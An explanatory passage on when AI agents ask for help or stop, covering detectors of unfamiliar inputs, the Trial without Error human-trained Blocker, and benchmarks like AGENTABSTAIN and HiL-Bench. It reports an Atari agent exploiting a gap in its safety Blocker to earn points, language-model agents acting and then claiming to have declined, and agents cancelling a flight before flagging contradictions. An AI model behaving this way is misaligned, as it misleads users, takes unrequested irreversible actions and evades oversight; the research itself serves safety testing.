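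With the confidence rules, the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. Random questions were spread over the whole level, so some came early enough for the teacher to help.

The number of questions was also a warning sign. The researchers set each threshold so that the agent would ask on a chosen share of steps in the training game. It asked on nearly the same share in the changed game, so moving the coin had hardly changed how often the agent had low confidence. A designer can make this comparison without a teacher.

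To find out how much better the agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two asking rules in the changed game, which is rarely possible in practice. Both did far better than all the others. With the rule that used the raw image, the agent asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the rule that used only the agent's internal features, it asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. This second rule had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The agent's features apparently didn't represent the coin, because running right had been enough to earn the reward in training, so a detector that used only these features could hardly register that the coin had moved.

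In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and tasks for a robot arm. They scored each method at several penalties per question and combined the results. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random with a tuned frequency beat more sophisticated rules in several environments. Confidence rules did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19, the reverse of the result in CoinRun. A designer therefore has to test several rules on the task itself rather than choose one by its reputation.

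The designer may need to choose the settings before the teacher is available. For this case, Danesh and colleagues trained a deliberately weak agent on a few tasks and let it ask the fully trained agent, which acted as the teacher. They then chose the settings that worked best for this pair. Rules tuned this way performed best in 14 environments. In the other five, the best method was to always ask, never ask or toss a coin at each step.

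Tuning with the real teacher and test environment would have improved the results only slightly in most environments. But the method requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do in the new conditions. The researchers also left out environments where they couldn't make the weak agent comparable, and their teachers were programs, which may behave differently from people.

### Why detecting unfamiliar inputs is difficult

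Many detectors reuse a network trained only on familiar data and check whether a new input produces unusual internal features or an unconfident prediction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that neither check establishes whether the input is unfamiliar. If a network has learned to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by colour alone, a red ball will produce ordinary features and a confident answer of "ripe". Training on more tomatoes won't necessarily help, because colour is still enough to tell ripe from unripe.

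An agent's actions make detection harder because they affect what it observes next. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander. Several detectors reliably found corrupted observations and sudden changes between modes of operation, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions remained difficult to detect. A delayed observation can look normal by itself, since only its relation to the agent's recent actions is wrong.

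A poorly designed test can also make a detector look much better than it is. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. One detector in the lunar lander had an AUROC of 0.90 when the test compared steps after a fault with earlier steps in the same run. But its scores drifted during a run even when nothing was wrong. When the test compared each step with the same step of a run without a fault, the AUROC was only 0.54.

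*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports these two figures and shows that the problem is more widespread, with eight of its 15 detectors appearing to find faults in runs that had none. A designer should therefore compare step 300 of a faulty run with step 300 of a clean run from the same starting conditions.

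Some detectors still scored well in the fairer comparison. In six simulated environments, with ten separately trained agents in each, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.958. It uses one network to predict the next state from the present one, and another to predict the present state from the next. It checks whether the gap in accuracy between the two predictions is unusual for that point in the run, and averages the result over the last 20 steps. A simpler version that only predicts the next state did about as well and raised the alarm sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend it.

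Even the best detector would make an agent ask far too often. When its threshold was set to catch 95% of faulty steps, it also flagged 12.8% of normal ones. Suppose an agent asks at every alarm, and one step in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Over 100,000 steps, the detector would miss 5 of the 100 unfamiliar steps and raise about 12,800 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the agent's questions would be about an unfamiliar step.

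With a constant false alarm rate, the number of questions grows in proportion to the length of the run, so it is not sublinear. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more unfamiliar steps. Averaging over 20 steps makes the detector more accurate but can delay the alarm. If a robot makes ten decisions per second, 20 steps take two seconds, which may be too long when it is about to fall.

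### A blocker that copied its teacher's mistakes

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a network could take over from a human who prevents catastrophes. For about four and a half hours, a person watched an agent learn an Atari game and blocked every action that would cause a catastrophe, as defined by the researchers. The researchers then trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and take the person's place for the rest of the agent's training.

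No catastrophes occurred in Pong and Space Invaders, where they were simple to recognise. In Road Runner, a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level. The Blocker reduced the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 1,000 deaths in 10 million frames.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner seemed to work well until the agent had played 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it, because dying at the right moment let it repeat part of the first level and earn more points. This position looked unlike the others, and the Blocker apparently didn't detect the danger. An agent that keeps learning can find such gaps in its protection by trial and error, so a test should continue as long as the agent will keep learning.

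The researchers then looked through the 20,000 frames they had used to train this Blocker and found mistakes in the human's labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the Blocker, and the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A designer whose agent makes a dangerous mistake should check the teacher's recorded answers before changing the algorithm.

Saunders and colleagues also paired the Pong Blocker with an agent they had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes. The Blocker still stopped every attempt. This test is useful because a cautious agent may rarely try the actions the protection has to stop.

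The Blocker had to stay on because the agents forgot what they had learned. After one agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 30%. The agents in the theorems about deferring don't have this problem, because they store answers or probabilities that further training can't erase. A designer who keeps training a network should repeat earlier safety tests after each update.

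The human's time was the main obstacle to using this method more widely. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per frame, one frame in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 such examples. The total was

0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds,

or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one frame in 100,000 showed an attempt. Collecting the same number of examples from such an agent would take about 110 days.

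### Language-model agents that should stop

Agents based on language models, which book travel or edit files by calling other programs, fit none of the theorems well. Researchers have begun to test directly whether these agents stop when they should. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, one task was fine, and the other had a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask for clarification. For example, a file might be labelled as the 2024 version when the official register lists the 2025 version as approved.

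An agent gets credit for a pair only if it completes the first task and holds back on the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%. The table shows the share of pairs the models got right in each scenario. The averages come from the individual scores in the paper.

| Why the agent should stop | Average of 17 models | Best model |
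|---|---|---|
| Evidence conflicts | 28% | 40% |
| Instructions contradict each other | 33% | 69% |
| The action has high stakes | 36% | 53% |
| The requested action is ambiguous | 39% | 53% |
| A necessary detail is missing | 51% | 69% |
| A risk appears during the work | 55% | 74% |
| A tool fails | 56% | 76% |
| The agent lacks the necessary tool | 67% | 97% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score, 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average score was 45.7%. The models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done, but stopped properly on only 59.1% of the others. They were no more careful when a task would change something, such as sending an email, than when it only involved getting information.

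When the agent should have stopped, it carried on without objecting in 19.7% of runs. In another 17.8%, it held back but didn't tell the user about the problem. In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed to have declined. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory.

In scenarios where the problem appeared during the work, 74% of the agent's failures came after it had received the warning sign. A better detector alone would not have prevented them, because the agent already had the evidence and went ahead anyway.

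In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask for information they need. They introduced three to five gaps, such as a missing value or a contradictory requirement, into each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated person questions and had to close every gap to succeed. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

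| Model | Database tasks, all information given | Database tasks, agent must ask | Programming tasks, all information given | Programming tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The GPT models rarely asked questions and tended to guess. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. It asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, but only 11% when it had the task description but no access to the database. Most gaps became visible only after work began, so an agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss them.

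Asking about everything doesn't solve the problem either, so Trinh and colleagues also measured what share of the agent's questions were relevant. They combined this with the share of gaps the agent asked about, using the harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low. If an agent asks about 80% of the gaps but only 8% of its questions are relevant, it scores 14.5%.

Training can improve these scores. The researchers rewarded a smaller model for each relevant question, penalised it for irrelevant ones, and gave it a further reward based on the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more new tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa.

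A tester should record what kind of response an agent gives as well as whether it stops. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) distinguishes between asking what the user wants, requesting a missing tool or permission, and declining a task that the agent can't do in its present setting. An agent that asks for clarification when it lacks permission has stopped, but the answer won't help it. The scores in both tests come from models available by spring 2026, and newer models may do better.

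### How many clean runs are enough

A test without a disaster doesn't show that the risk is zero. Suppose each run independently ends in disaster with probability p. The chance of m clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^m. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m.

A clean record of m runs shows, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is below about 3/m. If the risk were higher, the chance of such a record would be less than 5%.

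| Clean runs | Risk per run is below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Showing that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 ends in disaster takes about 3,000 runs without a disaster. If one disaster occurs in a test with a fixed length of m runs, the limit rises to about 4.7/m, so the same claim requires about 4,700 runs. A designer who changes the agent after a disaster has to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

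The runs must also resemble the agent's real work and be independent of each other. Repeating the same 30 game levels 100 times doesn't give 3,000 independent runs. If the agent learns as it works, one run is everything the agent does, from its first step to its last. A thousand short tests of the trained agent don't measure the risk it took while learning or show what it will learn later.

A designer can sometimes save runs by testing a known danger separately. Suppose a warehouse robot meets a wet floor in 1% of its runs. If the designer starts 30 runs on a wet floor and none ends in disaster, the risk on wet floors is below about 10%. The risk from wet floors in an ordinary run is then below about 10% of 1%, or 1 in 1,000. Reaching the same bound with ordinary runs would take about 3,000 of them. The designer still needs ordinary runs to find dangers that nobody thought to test, because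 this calculation covers only wet floors.
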